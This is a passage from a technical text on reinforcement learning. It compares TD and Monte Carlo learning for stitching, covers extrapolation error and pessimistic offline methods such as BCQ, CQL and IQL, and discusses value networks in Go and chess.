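Monte Carlo learning sets Q(2, up) to 0 because every recorded walk that began with this step ended in state 5. TD also succeeds without taking the maximum. If it averages over the recorded actions in state 3 instead, half of which go right, the result is 0.45.

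The difference arises because TD assumes that what can happen after state 3 doesn't depend on how the agent got there. This lets it join the end of one walk to the beginning of another. Monte Carlo learning doesn't join walks, and estimates a state's value only from what followed in the walks that visited it.

Ghugare and colleagues turn this into a definition. Pool all the walks, and let β be the policy that imitates the pooled data, choosing each action in a state as often as it occurs there. In state 3, β goes up half the time and right half the time. By an older theorem, β visits each state exactly as often as the original policies do on average. But it connects different pairs of states. It gets from state 2 to state 4 half the time, whereas the original policies never do. They measure stitching as

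(success on pairs that β connects) − (success on pairs that a single original policy connects).

If the result is near 0, the learner copes with the new pairs about as well as with the familiar ones.

The guarantee for function fitting doesn't cover the new pairs. Each training example pairs two states from the same walk. State 2 and goal 4 both appear in training, but never in the same walk, so the pair has probability 0. On a test of such pairs, Aaronson and colleagues' ratio ρ is 0, however much data there is.

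### What supervised learners do instead

Some systems use no value function. Given a recorded state and a goal that the agent reached later in the same walk, they learn to reproduce the recorded action. Decision Transformer does this with a transformer that also sees the recent history, and RvS does it with a simpler network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats weak stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

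In the five-state example, every recorded action with goal 4 is "right", and every recorded action in state 2 is "up". The data don't include state 2 with goal 4, so the network could follow either rule there and may output the wrong action.

Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers that differed only in their random initialization on a small map of this kind. Three ignored the goal in the starting state and happened to go the right way. The other seven ignored the state and failed. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, all ten failed. A supervised method can therefore appear to stitch because of an accidental cue.

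A method can also appear to stitch because the test is too easy. In a popular set of maze recordings, most of the start–goal pairs used for testing already occurred in the training data. Ghugare and colleagues therefore made new recordings in six mazes, some with a rolling ball and others with a four-legged robot called an ant. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, with a small overlap between regions, and the test required the agent to cross from one region to another. Both supervised methods did poorly. In the ball mazes, giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

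Their remedy, *temporal data augmentation*, changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. It takes a recorded example and looks for another walk that passes close to the example's goal. It then replaces the goal with a state from later in that walk. In the five-state case, one recorded example is "in state 2, with goal 3, go up". The other policy's walk also passes through state 3 and continues to state 4, so the method can add "in state 2, with goal 4, go up", which supplies the missing pair.

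With this change, each of the two methods improved in five of the six mazes. The change also helped on most image-based tasks, including one where each data-collecting policy had picked up only one of two keys and the test required both. Across the ten environments, performance improved by up to a factor of 2.5. But the method needs a measure of distance to decide which walks pass close to a goal, and two points on opposite sides of a maze wall can be close together but a long walk apart.

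An ordinary supervised learner can therefore stitch if its examples already reflect which walks connect. TD puts the same information into its targets. A learned model of the environment can also supply it. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with supervised learning, partly because bootstrapping often diverges when Bellman completeness fails.

### Pooling data where paths cross

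Joining walks also helps when every combination occurs in the data, but only rarely. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random and either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page shared by all versions. A few of those who click then buy. A version's value is the share of its visitors who buy.

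Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 4% of those who click buy. The true value of every version is 0.2%, or two sales per 1,000 visitors. Monte Carlo learning counts each version's sales separately. By chance, about a seventh of the versions would have no sales, and another seventh would have four or more. TD multiplies a version's own click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from all of the about 5,000 people who reached it.

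| Method | Data behind the estimate for one version | Typical error, where the true value is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | About 2 sales | 0.14 percentage points |
| TD | About 50 clicks, plus 200 sales from all versions | 0.03 percentage points |

Cheikhi and Russo prove what determines the size of this benefit when there is plenty of data. For each state a visitor may pass through, take the share of all its visitors who came by way of the version in question. Then average these shares, giving more weight to states that add more randomness to the return. The result is TD's squared error divided by Monte Carlo's. In the shop, 96.2% of the randomness arises at the checkout, where one visitor in 100 came from any given version. The other 3.8% arises on the page itself, where all of them did:

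0.962 × 0.01 + 0.038 × 1 ≈ 0.048

TD's squared error is therefore about 21 times smaller. If paths from different starting points never met before the end, the ratio would be 1 and the two methods would give the same answer.

An agent choosing between actions needs the differences between values more than the values themselves, and TD's advantage can be even larger for these differences. In a simulated process with five states at each of about 120 steps, TD's squared error was about five times smaller for single values and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two values. Both values rely on the same estimates for later states, so errors in those estimates largely cancel in the difference.

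All this depends on what the state description leaves out. If the checkout state recorded which version the visitor had seen, visitors who saw different versions would no longer share a state, and TD could not pool their data. If the version affected purchases at the checkout but the state did not record it, TD would pool visitors who differ, and its estimates would be biased. Unlike in the five-state example, Monte Carlo learning would get the right answer in the shop, given enough visitors.

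### When paths hardly ever cross

In most realistic tasks, recorded paths rarely pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, by Michał Bortkiewicz and colleagues, compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper with a fly in a room. The ant often crosses its own path, but the fly hardly ever does, and a robot with many joints is more like the fly.

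The paper therefore distinguishes two cases. In *exact stitching*, one recorded path leads from the start to a waypoint and another leads from that waypoint to the goal. In *generalised stitching*, no single waypoint connects the two paths, so bootstrapping alone is not enough and the network also has to treat different states as similar.

To test both, Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. The grid has no walls, so the agent can't get stuck. All the agents learned online from their own attempts and chose actions directly from the learned values, without a separate policy network.

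The Quarters test covers exact stitching on a six-by-six board. During training, all the boxes start in one quarter and have to go to an adjacent one, while in the test they have to go to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent could take them through an adjacent quarter, since it has practised both halves of that trip. With one box, DQN trained with TD was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test than on their training tasks. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes.

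One box can be in 36 places on this board, but four identical boxes can be arranged in 58,905 ways. With several boxes, the agent sometimes puts one down in the diagonal quarter before it has moved the others out of the starting quarter. The network then has to evaluate arrangements that never occurred in training. The 0% therefore reflects errors on unfamiliar arrangements as well as any failure to join the two halves of the trip.

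The Few-to-Many test avoids this complication. During training, one of three boxes is already on a target and the agent moves the other two. In the test, it has to move all three. Every state in the test could have occurred in training, but the combination of starting position and goal is new. Nearly all methods, with and without TD, did almost as well on the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which probably explored too little. One Monte Carlo method, contrastive RL (CRL), also did well at moving four boxes after training with three, though DQN with TD had the best results on the harder versions.

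Monte Carlo learning has no explicit mechanism for joining paths. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the network's internal representation of states probably joins them. A network that had learned to carry any misplaced box to a free target would pass the test. That rule would let the agent solve tasks that no recorded attempt had solved, even if one could object that it isn't really stitching.

When they replaced a critic that had two layers of 256 units with one that had eight layers of 1,024, the generalisation gap narrowed. In the paper's first version, from October 2025, they concluded that network size mattered considerably more than the choice between the two learning methods. The ICML 2026 version, retitled *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes the milder claim that TD's slight lead narrows as networks grow.

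However, they varied the critic's size only in Few-to-Many, so we don't know whether a large network would also remove TD's advantage in Quarters, where it was clearest. They also acknowledge other limits, including the simple grid, the small set of actions and algorithms, and a reward that arrives only when every box is in place. On this evidence, TD has a real advantage in exact stitching, but much of the recombination that people credit to it may come from the network.

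### Rolling balls, ants and humanoids

*OGBench* (2024), a collection of tests for agents that learn from fixed recordings, includes mazes designed for stitching. Each recorded walk spans at most four cells of the maze, and the agent may have to join up to eight walks to reach a goal. These are the success rates in the medium-sized maze:

| Method | How it learns | Rolling ball | Ant | Humanoid |
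|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | Imitates recorded actions | 23% | 45% | 29% |
| CRL | Monte Carlo values | 0% | 53% | 36% |
| GCIQL | Bootstrapped values (Q and V) | 21% | 29% | 12% |
| GCIVL | Bootstrapped values (V only) | 70% | 44% | 12% |
| HIQL | GCIVL's values, used to choose subgoals as well as actions | 74% | 94% | 88% |

The ball moves in two dimensions, so its paths often cross, and GCIVL beats the Monte Carlo method by a wide margin. With the ant and the humanoid, whose many joints make exact crossings unlikely, the Monte Carlo method beats both GCIVL and GCIQL. The comparison between the ant on paper and the fly would suggest roughly this pattern. But these methods differ in more than their targets, and GCIQL's poor result with the ball shows that bootstrapping doesn't guarantee success even when paths cross often.

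HIQL's results are harder to interpret. It learns the same kind of value function as GCIVL but first picks a nearby subgoal and then an action for reaching it. With the ant, this more than doubles the success rate, so GCIVL's values must contain useful information that its simpler policy doesn't use. *MSPR* (2026), which improves how a network represents states and goals, raised success in this maze to 78%, from 56% with the better of two earlier representation methods. HIQL still beat it in all five stitching environments the paper covers, which the paper attributes to HIQL's subgoals.

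*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses subgoals, but a generative model proposes them. Its method stitches well in several mazes, but HIQL is still better in some of the ant and humanoid mazes. The paper suggests bootstrapping is the likely reason. Subgoals and bootstrapping may each be part of the explanation. Subgoals account for most of the difference between GCIVL and HIQL, and bootstrapping may contribute to the difference between HIQL and the diffusion method, since both of those use subgoals.

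Bootstrapping one step at a time is also less reliable on long tasks, because each step can add an error to the target. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with very large recorded datasets rather than short fragments. In a giant humanoid maze, one-step TD succeeded 3% of the time and Monte Carlo learning 79%. On a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons, the figures were 19% and 47%. The paper's method estimates the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its two halves, which requires far fewer successive estimates. It solved the puzzle 97% of the time and matched Monte Carlo learning in the maze. However, it takes its halfway points from within a single recorded walk, and it did much worse when they were chosen at random from the whole dataset. The results therefore don't show that a learner can freely join separate walks.

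*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, by Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), provides the most direct evidence that representations can join separate pieces of experience. They trained a policy to imitate recorded actions and, at the same time, to predict its own internal representation of states that came later in the same walk. States that follow one another then get similar representations. In the five-state example, goals 3 and 4 would have similar representations, so an agent in state 2 with goal 4 would go up, as it had learned to do for goal 3.

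Averaged over eight sets of recordings, this raised success from 26% for plain imitation to 35%. A version that learned its representation with TD reached 32%. TD was better in the ant mazes with direct readings of the robot's position and worse in the humanoid mazes, so the overall difference is weak evidence of which is better in general. Lawson and colleagues explain that TD represents where the pooled policy β can go, whereas their method averages over where each original policy went. Because all the policies share one network, their method can still pick up connections between the policies' walks. None of the methods they compared could reach the distant goals in the giant mazes, where an agent has to join about eight walks.

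## Predictions outside the data, and what maximising does to them

Neural networks seem to do much of the joining of separate records that people credit to bootstrapping, because they give similar outputs for similar states. For the same reason, a value network outputs a value for every state and action, including combinations missing from the data. An agent that picks the action with the highest value may therefore pick one that the data doesn't contain for that state.

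### What a network predicts on its own

Many value networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on curved functions and examined their predictions beyond the training inputs. Along any line leading away from the origin, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the data. A fitted straight line explained more than 99% of their variation. For two-layer networks of unlimited width, Xu and colleagues prove that the slope at distance t in direction v,

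[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h,

approaches a constant, and that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Suppose the corridor continues far to the left of square 1, and a network is trained only on squares 3, 4 and 5, with values 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If it continues the slope between squares 3 and 4, its prediction drops by 0.09 per square. Ten squares to the left of square 3, it predicts −0.09, but the true value is 0.28, and no value in this corridor can be negative.

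A straight line is correct if the true function is also straight and the training data cover every direction. If one input never varied in training, or was always positive, the networks often got even straight functions wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that networks with the right non-linear step built in could handle larger graphs than those they had trained on. For shortest paths, that step is taking a minimum over neighbouring points, and the rest of the calculation is addition. Shortest paths obey a form of the Bellman equation, so a value network could extrapolate well in the same way, but its designer would have to know the right structure in advance.

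Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a different pattern. They tested image and text networks on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. On eight datasets, the predictions moved towards a constant, which was roughly the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. With squared error, the best such prediction is the average of the training labels.

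They trace this to the later layers, whose weights respond strongly to a few patterns that the training inputs share. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input, and these produce something close to the constant.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues study inputs that move ever further in one direction, so their values keep growing. Kang and colleagues mostly change what a picture contains, while its pixel values stay within their usual range. A robot's action consists of a few numbers that can easily go beyond the recorded range, so straight-line extrapolation probably describes predictions for actions better. The drift towards a constant is more relevant when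 the state is an image. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this drift, including adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for because the network gets them wrong.

The drift can make an agent cautious. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming the object in a picture. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. With ten possible objects, the average reward for naming any particular one is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every object and stayed near 0 for declining, so the agent declined more often, while an ordinary classifier kept guessing.

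The constant prediction may be less helpful in Q-learning, which Kang and colleagues leave to future work. If an unseen action is given the average value in the data, it will be rated above every recorded action in any state where those actions are all worse than average.

A small design change, adding *layer normalisation*, can prevent the straight lines. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network (averaged over its random initial weights) bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. When they fitted small networks to a wave, a straight line and a parabola, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while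 normalised ones soon levelled off.

A bounded prediction can still be wrong. On the straight line, levelling off was a mistake because the trend continued. The theoretical bound also grows with the number of training examples, so it may be far above any realistic value.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. With 100 actions it would be 2.51. Choosing the maximum selects the action with the largest positive error. The same thing happens when people train a language model to score highly on a reward model.

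Q-learning puts this maximum into its targets. If all rewards are 0 and γ is 0.99, the first round of targets averages 0.99 × 1.54 ≈ 1.52 instead of 0. The next round starts from values that are already 1.52 too high and adds the bias again, which gives 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) ≈ 3.03. In general,

new error = γ · (old error + 1.54),

and this approaches 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01 ≈ 152, although every true value is 0.

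This is close to a worst case, because it assumes fresh noise in every round and ten equally good actions. If one action were clearly better than the rest, noise would seldom change which estimate was highest. Averaging 100 tries of each action would cut the noise to 0.1 and the bias per round to about 0.15, but an untried action has no observations to average.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, a 2025 paper from LG AI Research and KAIST, tested what maximising does to a network's trends outside the data. The researchers first fitted Q to recorded robot actions, with no maximum in the targets, and then searched for the action with the highest Q. On four sets of recordings, the recorded actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the greatest possible strength, while the actions with the highest Q averaged between 95% and 99%. Layer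 normalisation made almost no difference. This shows that the maximum tends to lie where the data offer little support, but it doesn't prove that the values were wrong, because full strength may sometimes be best.

### One wrong number in the corridor

The damage need not stay with the unseen action. Take again the corridor record in which nobody ever stepped left from square 1, and the network that puts this step at 2, when its true value under the best policy is 0.59. Suppose that the record contains every other step, and that training on those steps doesn't change the estimate. Q-learning then gives:

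| Square | Correct value | Value after Q-learning | Action with the highest Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 0.729 | 1.8 | Left |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.62 | Left |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.458 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 1.312 | Left |

Even on square 5, one step from the door, the agent turns round and walks to the far wall. The learned values match their targets perfectly on every recorded step, so checking the fit on held-out steps from the same record would not reveal this error.

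Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this kind of mistake *extrapolation error*. An *offline* agent, which learns only from a fixed record, cannot correct it. They point out that the mistake can even be useful for an agent that collects its own data, because trying an overrated action corrects the estimate and makes the agent explore actions it knows little about.

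This correction works only for overestimates. An agent has no reason to try an action it underrates, so the mistake can persist even online. Underestimates do less damage to the other values than overestimates do, because taking a maximum discards low estimates.

### Two agents, one set of data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a critic and a policy network, which learns to choose actions the critic scores highly. In each of three experiments, one agent controlled the robot and another learned from the recorded steps without acting.

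| Experiment | Data for the agent that never acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Every step from a million steps of the acting agent's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions | Poor performance and highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The acting agent's steps as they happened, with both agents learning from them | Far worse than the acting agent in every trial, with diverging values |
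| Imitation | A million steps by a fully trained agent | The learner soon abandoned the expert's actions, its values diverged, and it failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most revealing because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, yet only the acting agent's values remained stable. When its critic overrated an action, its policy took that action and the outcome entered the data, correcting the mistake. The other agent's critic overrated different actions, which the acting agent had no reason to try, so the data did not correct those mistakes.

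Who collected the data made a very large difference in this experiment, whereas in ordinary regression it makes none once the dataset is fixed. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of maximising, because bootstrapping from another policy's data can diverge even without maximising, as in the two-state example.

In the imitation task, simply copying the recorded actions would have worked well, and it did best in Fujimoto and colleagues' later comparison. Adding a value function made the agent worse because it led the agent to deviate from the expert's actions.

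### When every action looks the same

Learned value functions don't always overestimate actions missing from their training data. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained networks to solve planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. A conventional planning program supplied optimal solutions to small puzzles, and the networks learned to predict the remaining cost after each of the program's actions. This was ordinary supervised learning, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the targets.

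The three network designs fitted the program's actions well, with average errors between 0.54 and 2.15. But their predictions for the other available actions differed from their predictions for the program's actions by only 0.71 to 0.96 on average. Often the predictions were identical for every action, so the agent chose at random.

In the corridor, for example, if the record contains only steps to the right, a network can fit it perfectly by ignoring the action and learning one value for each square. The network then gives every action in a square the same value, so its predictions can't be used to choose an action.

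Müller and colleagues added a penalty whenever the predicted cost of an action the program had not taken was less than one step above the cost of the optimal solution. The average difference between actions rose to between 4.69 and 7.66. With one of the designs, the original networks could stack blocks only in puzzles up to size 5, while those trained with the penalty could do so up to size 54. The penalty sometimes teaches the network something false, because a puzzle can have several optimal actions and the program takes only one. This does little harm when choosing an action, since the program's action is always among the best, but that isn't guaranteed for the actions in records of mediocre behaviour.

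### Choosing only among familiar actions

One way to prevent extrapolation error is to restrict the agent to actions like those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones in a given state. It draws n candidates, adjusts each by at most Φ using another network, and picks the candidate with the highest Q. The agent imitates the recorded behaviour when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning when there are very many candidates and no limit on the adjustment.

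In the corridor, BCQ would never propose a step left from square 1, so the estimate of 2 would do no harm. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general version of this for lookup tables in environments without randomness. If the data consist of complete walks, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best policy that uses only those actions, and from any recorded state that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The result requires an environment without randomness because a random outcome may take many observations to estimate, rather than one.

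On the robot tasks, BCQ always matched or beat the policy that generated the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also learned well from expert data in which the researchers replaced 30% of the actions with random ones and added noise to the rest, while plain imitation copied the bad actions along with the good.

The restriction also rules out useful generalisation. If stepping left from square 1 opened a second door worth 2, the original estimate would have been right, but BCQ would never use it. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue more generally that policy constraints can prevent an agent from learning the best policy.

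### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Another approach leaves all actions available but makes the unfamiliar ones look worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. A common version of their method, CQL, minimises

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ · (target − prediction)²,

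where the sum runs over all actions and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so it mainly penalises whichever action currently has the highest value.

On square 1, suppose that Q is 2 for left and 0.656 for right. The penalty then pushes the value for left down and the value for right up, each with a force of 0.79α. The squared error pulls the value for right back towards its target, but the record has no target for left, so the value for left keeps falling. Once it is below the value for right, the maximum no longer selects it, and the inflated values on the other squares come down too.

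Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the learned value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the values of frequently recorded actions can still be too high. With more data, a smaller α is enough. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, particularly on data from a mixture of policies.

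But the penalty raises the value of every recorded action, good or bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random behaviour on two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data increased.

A more selective approach lowers a value only where it is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues train two Q networks and subtract half the difference between their estimates from the average. If the networks give 2 and 0.4 for stepping left, the cautious estimate is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If they give 0.66 and 0.64 for stepping right, it is 0.64, and the agent goes right. This works only if the networks' estimates differ where they are wrong. Two networks that continue the same upward trend will give similar estimates, so little is subtracted. The LG and KAIST paper cites earlier work in which some datasets required up to 500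 networks.

That paper's remedy is meant to make the trend slope downward. It trains the network to output the lowest possible value for actions 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the robot can perform, so it never directly penalises an action the robot could use. It also multiplies all rewards by a large number. Combined with layer normalisation, this makes the network distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on the values of distant actions.

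To illustrate the effect of scaling rewards, the paper uses a function whose true values keep rising outside the data. Scaling makes the network's predictions fall there, so they become less accurate. The researchers accept this because the network has no information about whether the true values rise or fall there, and a missed opportunity usually does less harm than a confident mistake.

### Never asking about unseen actions

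CQL still computes values for unfamiliar actions in order to lower them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid computing them during training at all. Their method, IQL, learns V(s) from the Q-values of recorded actions only, using a lopsided squared error:

loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates have equal weight, and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large when V(s) is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so V(s) moves towards the value of the best recorded action. It approaches that value as τ approaches 1.

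In the five-state example, half of the recorded actions in state 3 go right, with a value of 1, and half go up, with a value of 0. The loss gives V(3) = τ. With τ = 0.9, the value of going up from state 2 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.45 from averaging and 0.9 from taking the maximum. IQL therefore keeps most of the benefit of stitching without using the values of actions that are missing from the data.

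Kostrikov and colleagues apply the lopsided error only to the choice of action. They use ordinary squared error for the random outcomes of each action, which averages over those outcomes. Otherwise, a reckless action that turned out well once would look good.

IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. In ant mazes that require stitching, it did much better than methods that evaluate the policy that produced the data and improve on it only once.

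It can undervalue states where good actions are rare in the data. If only one in ten recorded actions in state 3 went right, V(3) would be 0.5 at τ = 0.9, half its proper value. Raising τ would help, but V would follow the highest estimates more closely, including those high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between these problems.

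IQL also gives up whatever the network could correctly infer about actions just outside the data. In *Quantile Q-Learning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a closely related method too conservative for this reason. They also train V on some of the policy's own actions, but aim for a lower point in the range of those actions' values than for recorded actions. With one group of settings, their method matched or beat the leading alternatives on a range of tasks, whereas the method it builds on often needed separate tuning for each dataset.

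### Uneven pessimism

All these methods err on the side of low values, and researchers often assume that agents generalise better when the methods are less pessimistic. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is consistent across situations that are really the same.

Their example is a robot arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. During training, its shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart. In the test, it can be anywhere on the circle. The task is the same at every angle, so the correct values are the same too. The researchers trained networks directly on values that they had deliberately lowered, either in the same way at all four points or differently from point to point. The best possible return was about 1:

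| Largest reduction in value | Test return, same reduction at every point | Test return, different reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The comparison is clearest in the row for a reduction of 1. Both kinds of network performed perfectly at the four training points, so nothing in training would have revealed the difference. At a reduction of 10, the unevenly trained networks did badly even in training.

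Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, consistent pessimism of any size can give optimal behaviour in the new positions, provided the best action's value stays far enough above those of the others. This may be why larger consistent reductions helped, since lowering the values of inferior actions widens that gap. Weltevrede and colleagues also construct cases in which mild but inconsistent pessimism is certain to fail, while much stronger, consistent pessimism succeeds.

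In real offline learning, the data determine how much pessimism lowers each value, so if they cover one position well and another badly, the values will be lowered unevenly. To counter this, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from a single shoulder position and added a loss that made the policy give the same output for rotated copies of a state. With recordings of mixed quality, this raised the test return from 0.34 to 0.96. Adding the rotated copies to the training data instead gave 0.68. The method requires knowing the symmetry beforehand, and the experiments cover only this one simple arm.

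### How much depends on the values?

Much effort goes into improving the values that offline agents learn. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) used 15,488 training runs to test whether poor values are what holds these agents back. They varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, and combined several ways of learning values with several ways of turning them into a policy.

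The method used to obtain the policy often mattered more than the method used to learn the values. IQL's weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions. DDPG+BC instead adjusts the policy to increase Q directly, while an imitation term keeps it near the data. Using the same values, DDPG+BC did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data, it scored 191, compared with 99 for weighted imitation. The values evidently contained useful information about actions slightly outside the data, which weighted imitation did not use.

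The other major limit was unfamiliar states. CQL and similar methods deal with unseen *actions* in recorded states, but a trained agent can also end up in states missing from the data. Park and colleagues let offline agents keep learning by acting, and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents' accuracy on recorded states hardly changed, but their accuracy on the states they visited improved, and their performance improved with it. Data that covered more states also tended to help, even when the wider coverage came from adding noise to an expert's actions.

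In another experiment, they left the trained networks unchanged and nudged each action at test time in the direction that increased Q:

a ← a + β · ∇Q(s, a),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the action and β is a small step size. This improved results on many tasks. A learned Q can therefore be a useful guide in new states, provided that the agent takes only a small step towards higher values instead of searching for the highest value anywhere.

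Park and colleagues chose methods that learn values without evaluating unseen actions, so they had already removed the extrapolation error that ruined the Hopper agents. Their conclusion applies to what limits performance after that, and their results don't show that the error is harmless.

One exception was a large ant maze with rare rewards and long, mediocre walks, where the choice of value-learning method mattered more than the choice of policy method. When rewards are that distant, learning the values is still the main difficulty, and the near-total failure of one-step TD in the giant humanoid maze of *Transitive RL* fits this.

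## Rare positions after very large training: Go and chess

Most of the agents that went wrong outside their training data had learned from limited records, so more data might help. Go and chess are good tests of this because programs can play millions of games against themselves, the rules determine who won, and a position means the same thing in training as in a match.

### Thirty million positions from thirty million games

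In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is "alive" if its owner can always prevent its capture, and "dead" if not.

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained its value network by Monte Carlo regression. The target was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so a network that always output 0 would have a mean squared error of 1.

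| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete games between people | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play | 0.226 | 0.234 |

When trained on complete games, the network memorised their results. Successive positions differ by a single stone but have the same target, the game's result, so the network can predict the winner by identifying the game instead of evaluating the position. If a game lasts about 150 moves, 30 million positions from complete games contain only about 200,000 separate results, whereas the second dataset contained 30 million. The second dataset also came from different players (AlphaGo's own policy network, playing itself), so the two test errors are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which is hard to explain except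 by the variety of games.

A small test error is evidence that a value network will be accurate on new positions from the same kind of play. In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, calls Lee the best player of the previous decade. In the game AlphaGo lost, Lee played a surprising 78th move and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis tweeted that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87.

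We can't tell from one game whether the position was unlike the training data or just very hard to judge. But a network whose average error is tiny can still lose by badly misjudging one position.

### Chess as plain regression

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reduced value learning to function fitting in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The targets stayed fixed throughout training and did not depend on the network's own predictions. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without looking ahead.

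The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memorising positions can't account for this because only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data.

The classification loss, which helped bootstrapped value functions so much, made little difference here. In a smaller test, a model trained with it solved 82.0% of puzzles, compared with 80.8% for one trained with squared error. This fits the earlier evidence that the classification loss mainly helps with noisy and moving targets.

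More data helped, but so did removing duplicate positions, which are frequent because common openings recur in thousands of games. When Ruoss and colleagues instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, a small network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, even though the number of examples was the same.

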